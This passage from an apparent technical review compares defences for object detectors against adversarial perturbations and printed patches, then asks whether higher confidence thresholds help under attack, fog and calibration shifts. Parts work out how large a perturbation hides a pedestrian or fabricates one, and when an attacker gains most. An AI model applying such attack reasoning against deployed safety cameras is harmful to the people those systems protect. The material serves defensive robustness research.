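An earlier method used only the first two penalties. Its target for the attacked image could drift because the student's features for the clean image change during training. The third penalty keeps those features close to the teacher's.

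The table gives results on VOC for GFLV2, a one-stage detector with a medium-sized backbone. Scores are AP averaged over ten IoU levels. MTD and Det-AdvProp both trained on clean and attacked images here, with a small attack of 2/255, so the main difference between them is whether the two kinds of image share normalisation statistics.

| Training | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 54.9 | 7.2 |
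| Further ordinary training | 53.9 | 8.5 |
| MTD, shared statistics | 53.4 | 14.4 |
| Det-AdvProp, separate statistics | 55.8 | 10.3 |
| UDFA, shared statistics | 56.1 | 14.8 |
| UDFA, separate statistics | 57.3 | 10.6 |

Separating the statistics raised clean accuracy but lost much of the robustness. This makes sense because the finished detector uses statistics collected only from clean images. UDFA with shared statistics did better, beating the original detector on clean images and slightly beating MTD under attack. With two smaller detectors, it raised clean accuracy by 0.9 and 1.1 points.

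Further ordinary training lowered the original detector's clean accuracy by a point, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Every remedy therefore looks a point better when compared with the further-trained detector than with the original.

Det-AdvProp's accuracy gain on clean VOC images also depended on the rest of the training. Without corrupted images in the training data, it beat the original detectors by 0.3 to 0.9 points. When Xu and colleagues added mildly corrupted images to every detector's training, Det-AdvProp fell 0.1 to 0.7 points behind the originals, although it still beat further ordinary training. The corrupted images had raised the smallest original detector's score from 51.1 to 55.2, a much larger gain than Det-AdvProp's. On corrupted test images, Det-AdvProp was still ahead by 2.4 to 3.4 points, but all the detectors had trained on mild forms of the same corruptions.

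UDFA's robustness is less certain than its clean accuracy because it was tested against weak attacks. Xu and colleagues averaged results over attacks of one, two and four steps, with the step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. With four steps and a budget of 8/255, each step moves a pixel by 2/255, so a pixel that moves the wrong way once can finish no more than 4/255 from its original value. The 20-step attack that revealed weaknesses in earlier defences can reverse a wrong move and still reach the limit. On VOC, an undefended Faster R-CNN with the same kind of backbone scored 9.4 under Xu and colleagues' attacks and 0.1 under the 20-step attack, both at an IoU of 0.5. UDFA's scores would probably also fall under the stronger attack.

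### A teacher for patched images

*KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation to defend against adversarial patches. The teacher, again a frozen copy of the original detector, sees clean images. The student sees each clean image and several patched versions of it. The loss has four parts, each with separate weights for clean and patched images.

The first part is the ordinary detection loss. The second compares the student's internal features for the patched image with the teacher's features for the same image with a plain black patch in its place. The student can't recover what the patch hides, so the black patch gives it a realistic target and trains it to ignore the patch's pattern. The third part compares class probabilities for overlapping boxes. The fourth depends on the detector, and compares objectness scores in Faster R-CNN or the transformer's final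 features in DETR. If the student's detection loss on a clean image falls below the teacher's, the student's own clean outputs become the target, so the teacher doesn't limit the student.

The team used only 200 COCO images for this training. They trained against one attack, DPatch, and tested against DPatch, Google's adversarial patch and a version of PGD confined to a patch. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

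| Detector and test attack | Clean, original | Clean, KDAT | Patched, original | Patched, KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, DPatch | 58.9 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 50.1 |
| DETR, Google patch | 54.8 | 57.9 | 31.0 | 43.5 |
| DETR, PGD patch | 53.4 | 55.9 | 32.7 | 43.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, DPatch | 48.3 | 50.6 | 22.9 | 34.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, Google patch | 51.9 | 50.1 | 16.4 | 31.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, PGD patch | 49.6 | 52.0 | 22.3 | 34.3 |

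The paper reports gains of 2 to 4 points on clean images and 10 to 15 under attack. The gains under attack match the table, but clean accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons and fell by 1.8 points in the sixth. This is still much better than plain adversarial training, which lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy on the same clean images by 11 to 21 points.

The clean scores differ between attacks because each test set contains only images on which that attack had fooled the original detector. This selection makes the original detector look worse under attack than it would on all images, and the clean gains may not extend to images that are harder to attack. The main comparisons also don't include a detector trained further on only the same 200 clean images. Some of the gain may come from further training, since AD-YOLO, a defence that learns "patch" as an extra class, also raised DETR's clean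 score from 58.9 to 61.3 on the DPatch images.

On photographs of people from the Inria dataset, KDAT raised clean mAP from 95.1 to 96.1, and raised mAP under three natural-looking patches left out of the training from 40–65 to 86–92. In a test on shop products, where only 30 images had printed patches, it raised mAP under attack from 56.8 to 78.8, but clean mAP fell from 96.9 to 95.6. Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues attribute the fall to a lack of matching clean photographs, which forced them to use images with the patches blacked out.

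However, the patches in the COCO tests were designed for the original detector. When the team optimised patches against KDAT instead, the average number of steps a successful attack needed rose only from 325 to 351 for Faster R-CNN and from 384 to 426 for DETR. An adaptive attacker therefore needs about a tenth more steps, so KDAT is a much weaker defence than the gains of 10 to 15 points suggest.

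### Starting from a robust backbone

Developers can also do much of the adversarial training before training the network on a detection dataset, by training the backbone on attacked ImageNet photographs. In the earlier Faster R-CNN results, this improved robustness and recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on VOC.

By contrast, the Det-AdvProp team had found that backbones pre-trained with adversarial images or other strong augmentation lost their advantages over ordinary backbones after up to 300 passes through COCO. But the team used ordinary training on COCO, which did not train the network to stay robust. Li and colleagues continued the adversarial training on the detection dataset and cut the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the usual value so that the backbone changed slowly.

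The results depended heavily on the learning rate. On VOC, Faster R-CNN with the robust backbone scored 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under the classification attack when the learning rate was reduced. At the full learning rate it scored only 54.2 and 21.2, almost the same as an ordinary backbone with the same optimiser (54.2 and 20.0). Freezing the backbone gave 64.5 and 30.0. With an ordinary backbone, even training for ten times as long could not replace robust pre-training, because the benefit levelled off.

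Li and colleagues used free adversarial training. The number of times it repeats each batch controls how much clean accuracy the detector loses. The undefended detector's clean score was 80.4.

| Adversarial training with the robust backbone | Clean | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 repeats | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 repeats | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 6 repeats | 64.7 | 31.1 |
| Full PGD, 10 steps | 68.9 | 32.4 |

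With two repeats, the loss in clean accuracy fell to 4.7 points, and the detector was still more robust than one with an ordinary backbone, which scored 19.0 under attack. Six repeats gave lower clean accuracy and less robustness than four. A developer can therefore avoid some of the loss without giving up robustness, but after that has to choose between clean accuracy and robustness.

The remaining loss of accuracy is largest for small objects. The next table gives clean AP on COCO, averaged over ten IoU levels, for three detectors with different designs. Each cell lists the scores after ordinary training, adversarial training with an ordinary backbone, and adversarial training with a robust one.

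| Detector | All objects | Large objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.5, 24.4, 29.9 | 52.6, 31.9, 40.7 | 24.3, 13.1, 15.0 |
| FCOS | 41.9, 22.6, 30.5 | 54.4, 29.5, 40.8 | 26.4, 12.5, 16.4 |
| DN-DETR | 41.4, 28.4, 31.8 | 62.0, 44.7, 49.6 | 19.4, 10.7, 12.5 |

With the robust backbone, the detectors kept 75% to 80% of their original accuracy on large objects but only 62% to 64% on small ones. This supports the sceptics' suspicion that adversarial training does more harm to the detection of distant objects, which have few pixels. These figures were measured directly on detectors, although on familiar kinds of image.

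Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the newer ConvNeXt-T helped further, raising Faster R-CNN's score on COCO, at an IoU of 0.5, from 49.3 to 55.4 on clean images and from 25.5 to 32.4 under attack. But ConvNeXt-T may also be more accurate after ordinary training, which the study did not report, so the rise in clean accuracy does not show that adversarial training reduced accuracy less. Robust pre-training typically takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, though developers can often download a backbone that is already trained.

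### Limiting how fast the output can change

Lébé and colleagues build robustness into the network's layers, with or without adversarial training. Their detector, LipSSD, is a version of SSD that limits how much its internal outputs can change when the image changes. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The constants of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers each have a constant of 1 has an overall constant of at most 1.

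For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix M, the constant is the most that M can stretch any input. Dividing M by this number brings the constant down to 1, but may leave other directions shrinking. If every layer halves the signal in some direction, less than a thousandth of it is left after ten layers. LipSSD therefore pushes all of a matrix's stretching factors towards 1 by repeating

M ← (3/2)M − (1/2)M Mᵀ M

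This changes a stretching factor s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, successive repeats give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

A low Lipschitz constant protects detections only if the scores for different classes stay far apart. The temperature, τ, which multiplies the network's outputs before the classification loss, controls this separation during training. Suppose the correct class leads the only alternative by 0.5. With τ = 20, the scaled lead is 10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995%, so training barely widens it. With τ = 2, the scaled lead is 1 and the probability is only 73%, so training keeps pushing the classes apart. A low temperature therefore gives more robustness, but the detector may misclassify examples near the boundary between classes.

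On VOC, the limits reduced clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 even without adversarial training, from 78.7 for SSD to 56.6 for LipSSD and 65.1 for SLipSSD, a version with looser limits. The team then trained both SSD and SLipSSD with MTD and tested them with six attacks, two that MTD uses in training and four that were new to the detectors.

| Test | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.1 | 61.2 |
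| Classification attack | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Localisation attack | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Hiding | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The reported gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks was only for the mislabelling attack. Gains on the other three unseen attacks were between 1.6 and 5.2 points, and SLipSSD did slightly worse on clean images and on the attacks used in training. The combination therefore extends robustness to more kinds of attack, but it still loses 17.5 points of accuracy on clean images compared with an ordinary SSD.

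Results were better on two simpler datasets, again without adversarial training. On KITTI, a set of driving images with three classes, SLipSSD scored 80.0 on clean images, against 79.8 for SSD, and 76.3 under the hiding attack, against 32.7. On LARD, which contains simulated views of airport runways, SLipSSD scored 95.4 on clean images, against 95.1 for SSD, and 24.4 under the hiding attack, against 16.0. But when the team applied the same limits to FCOS, clean accuracy fell from 78.7 to 74.7 on KITTI and from 96.5 to 88.8 on LARD. Whether the limits reduce clean accuracy may therefore depend on the detector as well as the dataset.

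The attacks on KITTI and LARD were also much weaker. Their budget of 1 limits the total change over a 1024 × 1024 image, which is about 0.14/255 per colour value if the attacker spreads it evenly. The budget of 5 in the VOC table is about 2.5/255 on that dataset's smaller images. An attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels, but these tests are still hard to compare with those at 8/255.

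Part of LipSSD's loss of accuracy on VOC may arise because its special layers cannot start from ordinary pre-trained weights. Lébé and colleagues suggest that a suitable backbone, pre-trained on ImageNet, might help. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs at the same speed.

### Random patches when data are scarce

The operator of a drone or a fixed camera may have only a few hundred labelled images from the site. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used 780 images of a side street seen from above for training and 63 for testing. The attacker puts a printed patch on a car's roof to hide the car from a YOLOv3 detector. The team found adversarial fine-tuning highly unstable, with bad results in every test.

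ARMOR uses random patches instead of optimised ones, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense. It has three stages. The first is ordinary training on the local images, with simulated weather. In the second, the training program blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car. This stops the detector from relying on the background and accustoms it to patches, but the detector can also learn that anything not black is a car. The third stage restores the original backgrounds to correct this.

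The third stage was needed because, after the second, many false alarms in the background held AP on clean images to only 0.64. The final detector had an AP of 1.00. The next table compares it with a detector from ordinary local training, giving average confidence in the real cars, with AP in brackets.

| Test | Ordinary local training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
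| Patch designed for the original detector | 0.36 (0.99) | 0.73 (1.00) |
| Patch designed for the defended detector | 0.14 (0.95) | 0.62 (0.97) |

The defence does not lower AP on clean images, but it lowers confidence by 0.04. This difference hardly matters at the usual threshold of 0.5. But ARMOR's average confidence under the adaptive attack was 0.62, so a threshold of 0.7 would probably miss more than half of the cars that it had protected. Confidence and AP also lead to different conclusions about the undefended system. Its AP of 0.95 shows that, with ordinary training, attacked cars still received higher scores than nearly everything else in the image, so a much lower threshold would have found most of them on this footage.

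Wang and colleagues also tried variations of the adaptive attack, the strongest of which started from a random pattern and reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48. On a second dataset, with 541 drone images of a car park, ARMOR's confidence on clean images was 0.90, compared with 0.94 after ordinary training. Under the adaptive attack, its confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training.

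On sharp images without a patch, ARMOR's average confidence was almost as high as that of ordinary training, but motion blur widened the gap. On blurred images without a patch, ARMOR averaged 0.65 and ordinary training 0.95. With a printed patch on the car, ARMOR's average was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.23 for ordinary training.

### No cost or a smaller cost

The next table shows the change in clean accuracy and the attack each team used to test the finished detector. Changes are in points of mAP or AP, relative to the undefended detector.

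| Remedy and test data | Clean change | Test attack |
|---|---|---|
| Det-AdvProp, COCO | +0.3 to +0.8 | None |
| UDFA with shared statistics, VOC | +0.9 to +1.2 | One to four steps, 8/255 |
| KDAT with DETR, COCO | +2.4 to +3.1 | Patches designed for the original detector |
| KDAT with Faster R-CNN, COCO | −1.8 to +2.4 | Patches designed for the original detector |
| SLipSSD, KITTI and LARD | +0.2 and +0.3 | 40 or more steps, very small budget |
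| ARMOR, side street | 0 | Patch designed for the defended detector |
| Robust backbone with four repeats, VOC | −10.7 | 20 steps, 8/255 |
| SLipSSD with MTD, VOC | −17.5 | 40 or more steps, about 2.5/255 |

Most of the results that show no loss of accuracy come from weak attacks or easy datasets. ARMOR is the main one tested against strong attacks, but it only had to detect one class of object in footage from one camera, and ordinary training already scored a perfect AP on its test set. On datasets with many classes, the defences that faced strong adaptive attacks across the whole image still lost at least 4.7 points. UDFA is the most likely exception, and testing it with a 20-step attack would be more useful than showing another small gain on clean images.

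Mixing clean and attacked images in training may not be enough on its own to prevent a loss of accuracy on clean images. *IPG* (2025) concludes that training on equal numbers of clean images and images with patches maintains clean accuracy, but its own detector scored somewhat lower on clean COCO images than one trained without patches.

Newer designs can also hide the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because a modern robust network may be as accurate as an older ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or similar design, and still finds a substantial loss of clean accuracy. That result doesn't transfer directly to detectors, but the same comparison would show how much of the improvement from ConvNeXt-T comes from losing less accuracy to adversarial training and how much from a better network.

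## Whether a higher threshold stops attacks or trades false alarms for missed objects

Raising the detection threshold helps an attacker who wants to hide an object, because the attack doesn't have to lower the object's score as far. Fog and darkness also lower the scores of real objects, so a detector with a higher threshold can miss more of them even without an attack. The number of additional misses depends on how many real objects score between the old threshold and the new one.

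### How a higher threshold helps a hiding attack

In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest image change that lowers an object's class score to the detection threshold. Their algorithm alters only the pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports, and runs the detector again after every step. It stops when no boxes are left or when it reaches a limit on steps or distortion. A higher threshold removes boxes from the output sooner, so the attack should need fewer steps and leave less distortion.

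The linear estimate used earlier for the background margin also works for hiding. If z is the logit of a real object, t the threshold and gᵢ the gradient at pixel i, the attacker needs a change of about

ε ≈ (z − logit(t)) / Σ|gᵢ|

The table assumes, as before, that each 1/255 of change can move the logit by 0.5. Budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Score before the attack | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
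|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.88 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | none needed |
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.8 | none needed | none needed |

In the earlier example, the pedestrian scores 0.88 (a logit of 2) and the patch of background scores 0.05 (a logit of −3). The budgets for hiding the pedestrian and for turning the background into a false pedestrian add up to 10/255 at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7. Changing the threshold changes how this total is divided between the two attacks, but the total itself depends only on the distance between the two logits and on how sensitive they are to the pixels.

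An attacker who would accept either a false alarm or a missed pedestrian will choose whichever needs the smaller perturbation. The best threshold against such an attacker is a score of 0.38, midway between the two boxes' logits, where both attacks need 5/255. Raising the threshold further makes the pedestrian easier to hide. The best threshold changes if the boxes differ in sensitivity. If each 1/255 moved the background's logit by 0.8 and the pedestrian's still by 0.5, it would be about 0.52. Raising a low threshold can therefore help, but in this example it stops helping well before 0.7.

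### Patches on people at different thresholds

Liang and colleagues measured the effect on six detectors. They trained a separate patch for each detector on 1,324 pictures that each contained one person, and tested it on 331 others. The patch was a square in the middle of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. For detectors with a fixed list of classes, the training lowered the highest "person" score anywhere in the output. For open-vocabulary detectors, it lowered the highest similarity between any image region and the word "person". Smaller terms in the loss kept the patch smooth and printable. The loss doesn't include the threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to know it.

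The tables give the attack's success rate at each threshold, again counting only people the detector still found behind a plain grey control patch.

| Threshold, fixed-class detectors | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

| Threshold, open-vocabulary detectors | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO Tiny | Grounding DINO Base |
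|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 29.3% | 22.5% |
| 0.3 | 18.2% | 63.6% | 54.9% |
| 0.4 | 23.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% |

Every increase in the threshold helped the attacker on every detector, but by very different amounts. With YOLO11s, two thirds of the people had no well-placed box scoring even 0.1. The patch had nearly eliminated their detections, so the threshold made little difference. With Grounding DINO Tiny, about three quarters of the people kept a well-placed box scoring between 0.1 and 0.4. The patch had only weakened these detections, so whether the attack worked depended on the threshold.

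In this test, a detector passes if any of its boxes overlaps the person well enough, and Liang and colleagues don't count false alarms, so a threshold of 0.1 looks better in the table than it would in use. They also don't state whether they chose the control images again at each threshold. If they kept the images that passed at the usual thresholds (0.5 for the fixed-class detectors and 0.3 for the others), some failures above those thresholds come from the patch covering the person rather than from its pattern. This can't explain the rise below the usual thresholds, which was 11 to 27 points for the fixed-class detectors and more than 50 for both versions of Grounding DINO.

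The study also included five small vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and reply with the coordinates of a box. They give no confidence score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust. Patches defeated them on 9% to 58% of the control images, compared with 18% to 78% for the detectors. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin a reply with a marker that determines whether a box follows. The patches suppressed this marker, and nearly all of these two models' failures were missing boxes. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates whether or not it can locate the person, so all of its failures were boxes in the wrong place.

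The wording of the request is the closest thing these models have to a threshold setting. With the patch unchanged, rewording the request raised the failure rate of MiniCPM-V 4.6 from 9.2% to as much as 42.7%, and lowered that of InternVL3-2B from 57.7% to as little as 28.0%. Alternatively, *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) computes a separate score and uses labelled examples to set a threshold on it. In a simulation with 400 examples and a target of at most 10% errors among the answers kept, this method found an acceptable threshold in 98% of trials and kept 81% of the answers on average. The simulation covered only natural errors, and a patch designed to fool the extra score as well would be a harder test.

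### Printed patches

Patches work less reliably in the real world than digitally. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, placed printed patches on objects in an indoor scene and recorded YOLOv5's confidence scores. The "person" in the scene was a picture. The table gives the average scores by patch width.

| Object | No patch | 4 cm | 7 cm | 11 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0 |
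| Bottle | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Potted plant | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the 4 cm patch hides nothing on average. At 0.7, the detector typically misses the bottle even without a patch, and the person is borderline, with an average unpatched score of 0.704 and a standard deviation of 0.029. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.7 would find the person in about 55% of frames without a patch and about 24% with the 4 cm patch. A patch that has little effect at 0.5 would therefore hide the person in more than half of the frames where the detector would otherwise find them.

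Schack and colleagues attributed a low score to a patch's pattern only if a patch of random noise left the score at least 0.3 higher. The 4 cm patch can't have met this condition, because it lowered the person's score only from 0.70 to 0.68. That drop may be due to the covered area or to chance. The cause makes no difference to the threshold, since a harmless sticker of that size would have the same effect.

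The 7 cm patch became much weaker in some conditions. The person's score recovered to about 0.5 when the team rotated the patch 30 degrees in the plane of the picture, to about 0.6 under reddish-purple light, and to 0.63 in the dimmest light. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would usually find the person in purple or very dim light, but raising the threshold to 0.7 would make it miss the person, so these failed attacks would succeed. The exact figures won't carry over to a street, because they come from one scene, and brighter light made the patch stronger on the person but weaker on the tennis racket.

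A higher threshold should do better against printed patches that cause false detections, but the evidence is also discouraging. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches, each designed to make one of three detectors report a particular object, such as a suitcase or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them in public places. The table shows how often each detector reported the intended object when shown patches designed for it, at a threshold of 0.30.

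| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, printed | Any object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 29% |

Braunegg and colleagues found that detections caused by a patch had a similar confidence distribution to other detections. If so, raising the threshold removes about the same share of real objects as of phantom detections. The latency attack Phantom Sponges stops raising a box's confidence once it passes the threshold. The loss used to train Braunegg and colleagues' patches had no such cutoff, so it did not concentrate phantom detections just above 0.30.

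The comparison is rough. The photographs have no labels for ordinary objects, so the "other detections" include everyday false alarms. Some of the phantoms are also reasonable guesses about a strange object. In the digital tests, detectors often classified square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts.

### Fog, night and unfamiliar places

Suppose fog lowers the pedestrian's logit in the worked example from 2 to 0.3, which corresponds to a score of 0.57. The detector still reports the pedestrian at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Fog also makes the pedestrian easier for an attacker to hide. At a threshold of 0.5, this takes a perturbation of 0.6/255 in fog, compared with 4/255 in clear air. At a threshold of 0.25, it takes 2.8/255 in fog.

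Fewer studies measure detectors at a fixed threshold than measure mAP. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, chose a threshold for each class on familiar images and kept those thresholds when testing the detectors on images from another source. They then added corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. Their error measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

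| Detector and subject | Familiar images | Another source | Another source, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, everyday objects | 59.5 | 74.9 | 84.4 |
| Deformable DETR, everyday objects | 55.9 | 72.3 | 81.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 54.3 | 73.1 | 83.0 |
| ATSS, driving | 53.2 | 71.5 | 81.5 |

The figures for familiar images are slightly too good, because the thresholds were chosen on those same images. Taylor and colleagues quote a more informative breakdown for Faster R-CNN. On driving images from the new source, it missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its boxes were false. The threshold had balanced the two errors on familiar images, but here it was far too strict for anyone who worries about misses. Raising it further would have removed some of the few false boxes but reduced recall, which was already below half.

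Part of the problem may be that scores become less reliable on a new kind of image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used on kinds of image they weren't trained on, explains that calibration often breaks down in this situation. Scores may become too high or too low, by different amounts for different classes and sizes of object, and where they become too low, a threshold discards correct boxes. In *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021), a detector trained on Sim10k, a set of computer-generated street scenes, was poorly calibrated on real streets, whereas one trained on the real streets was much better calibrated.

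Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, compared each box's score with how well the box overlapped a real object, and adjusted the scores on familiar images to reduce the gap. For Deformable DETR on city streets, the average gap after adjustment was 9.0 points, and it rose to just 10.0 when they added fog. But the detector's overall error rose from 56.8 to 69.5. The gap is measured only on boxes that the detector reports, so a pedestrian who gets no box doesn't affect it. Scores can therefore stay about as accurate in fog while many more people go undetected.

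Other changes did make the scores less reliable. With everyday objects, the adjusted detector's gap grew from 7.7 points on familiar images to 17.2 on images from another source, slightly worse than the 16.4 it had on those images without adjustment. When Kuzucu and colleagues set thresholds on one collection of images and used them on another, the overall error rose from 57.3 to 61.5 for everyday objects and from 57.2 to 60.3 for city streets.

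Training methods that improve calibration usually help less on images unlike the training data. *Cal-DETR* (2023) reports that its method narrowed the gap between score and precision by 4.4 points on ordinary COCO images but by 1.9 on corrupted ones, though one of its detectors was an exception. Better recognition doesn't guarantee better-calibrated scores. In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024), training on more varied images made a detector generalise better but worsened its calibration, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images, until it was also trained to give consistent outputs.

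### Thresholds for each class or condition

Supporters of a higher threshold can reply that these faults come from a badly chosen number, and detectors do need different thresholds. In tests by Oksuz and colleagues, overall error on COCO was lowest at a threshold of about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and at those settings both detectors output about six boxes per image. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore strict for ATSS but normal for Faster R-CNN.

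However, tuning a separate threshold for each class on clear images helped Faster R-CNN only slightly on other clear images and not at all on corrupted ones. Using 0.5 for every class instead increased its error on everyday objects in the new source's images from 74.8 to 76.2, but its error on corrupted images was 84.7 either way.

Conformal prediction offers a stronger reply, a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied it to two small detectors that raise an alarm if any box in an image scores above the threshold. The method takes n labelled images that contain fire or smoke, sorts them by their highest score, and uses the score in position k as the threshold, where

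k = α(n + 1), rounded down

and α is the largest acceptable share of misses. With 999 images and α = 5%, k is 50. If a new fire image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 possible positions, so the chance that it falls below the fiftieth is at most 5%.

At conventional fixed thresholds, the two detectors behaved quite differently.

| Detector | Threshold | Fire or smoke images missed | False alarms on other images |
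|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.9% |

To keep misses to 5%, the method set thresholds of about 0.28 for YOLOv8n and 0.42 for YOLOv5s. Both met the target on new images from the same collection, with false alarms on about 2% of images. A 1% target was harder to meet and raised false alarms to 7% or more, because the detectors produced no box for some fires.

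The guarantee is an average over all fire and smoke images. At the 5% target, the detectors missed under 1% of images that showed both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of those that showed only smoke. Smoke is often the earliest sign of a fire, so the method met its target overall but exceeded 5% on the images that matter most for an early warning. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem for a classifier that recognises targets in sonar images. With a single threshold, the classifier found 83% of targets overall, but between 69% and 91% depending on which of three vehicles carried the sonar. One vehicle had only 52 targets, so some of this spread may be chance.

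Conformal risk control extends the idea to images with several objects. For each possible threshold, it computes R, the average share of objects missed per image, and chooses the highest threshold for which

R × n/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 calibration images and a limit of 20%, R can be at most 19.6%. The designer chooses what counts as an error. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* includes a definition that counts an error only when the detector reports fewer boxes than there are objects. False boxes are included in that count, so an attacker could hide two pedestrians and fabricate two others without changing it.

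Taylor and colleagues instead require each object to have a matching box. They calibrated a detector to miss at most 20% of objects on DAWN, a set of photographs of traffic in bad weather. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses to about 19% in each, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. This supports the reply, but choosing the right threshold requires knowing the weather, and the team's attempts to recognise fog from the camera alone didn't work. Between 11% and 18% of objects never got a matching box at any score, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate below that share.

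A separate threshold for each condition also has to be lowest where visibility is worst, whereas defending against fabricated objects requires a high threshold. An attacker who wants to fabricate objects would therefore attack at night, when the threshold is lowest.

All these guarantees assume that new images resemble the calibration images. If they don't, the limit on misses weakens by an amount that grows with the total-variation distance between the two kinds of image, which ranges from 0 (statistically identical) to 1 (no overlap). Developers normally can't measure this distance for future conditions, such as tomorrow's weather. For attacked images it is probably close to 1, since the perturbations almost never occur naturally, and the guarantee then puts no useful limit on misses. Calibrating on attacked images would help only against an attacker who kept using the same attack.

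### When a higher threshold pays

The right threshold depends on λ, the number of false alarms that an operator would accept to avoid one miss. Written with λ, as Taylor and colleagues do, the cost rule given earlier for distant objects is to keep any box whose chance p of being real satisfies

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If the scores are well calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 suits an operator who considers the two errors equally bad, and 0.25 suits one who considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if a false alarm is 2.3 times as bad as a miss, and 0.9 only if it is nine times as bad. Few operators of a driver-assistance system would accept either ratio.

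With λ = 10, a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, so the rule keeps any box with at least a 9.1% chance of containing a real object. Taylor and colleagues estimated these probabilities on one set of driving images and applied them to DAWN's fog images, where 17% of the boxes near the cut-off contained real objects. The cut-off was therefore too high for fog. But setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the weighted total of misses and false alarms by no more than 3%. The separate thresholds made miss rates more even across weather types but produced more false alarms, so they are worth using if a law or contract limits misses and otherwise bring little benefit.

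Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile depends partly on how rare the objects are. In Sandireddy's results, raising YOLOv8n's threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 makes it miss fires in 13 more of every 100 fire images and raise false alarms on 1.7 fewer of every 100 other images. If fires are rare, the second figure applies to far more images. The next table gives the break-even point, the number of false alarms that one missed fire image would have to count for before the higher threshold did more harm than good.

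| Share of images with fire or smoke | YOLOv8n | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 100 | 13 | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 131 | 328 |

For a camera that sees a fire in one image out of 1,000, the higher threshold can be the better choice even if missing an image with fire is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. This is consistent with the cost rule, because when fires are rare, a box with a score of 0.4 is much less likely to contain a real fire. The break-even points are probably too high for an ordinary camera, since many of the images without fire in this collection show clouds, fog or lamps that resemble fire, and an ordinary view would cause fewer false alarms even before the threshold was raised.

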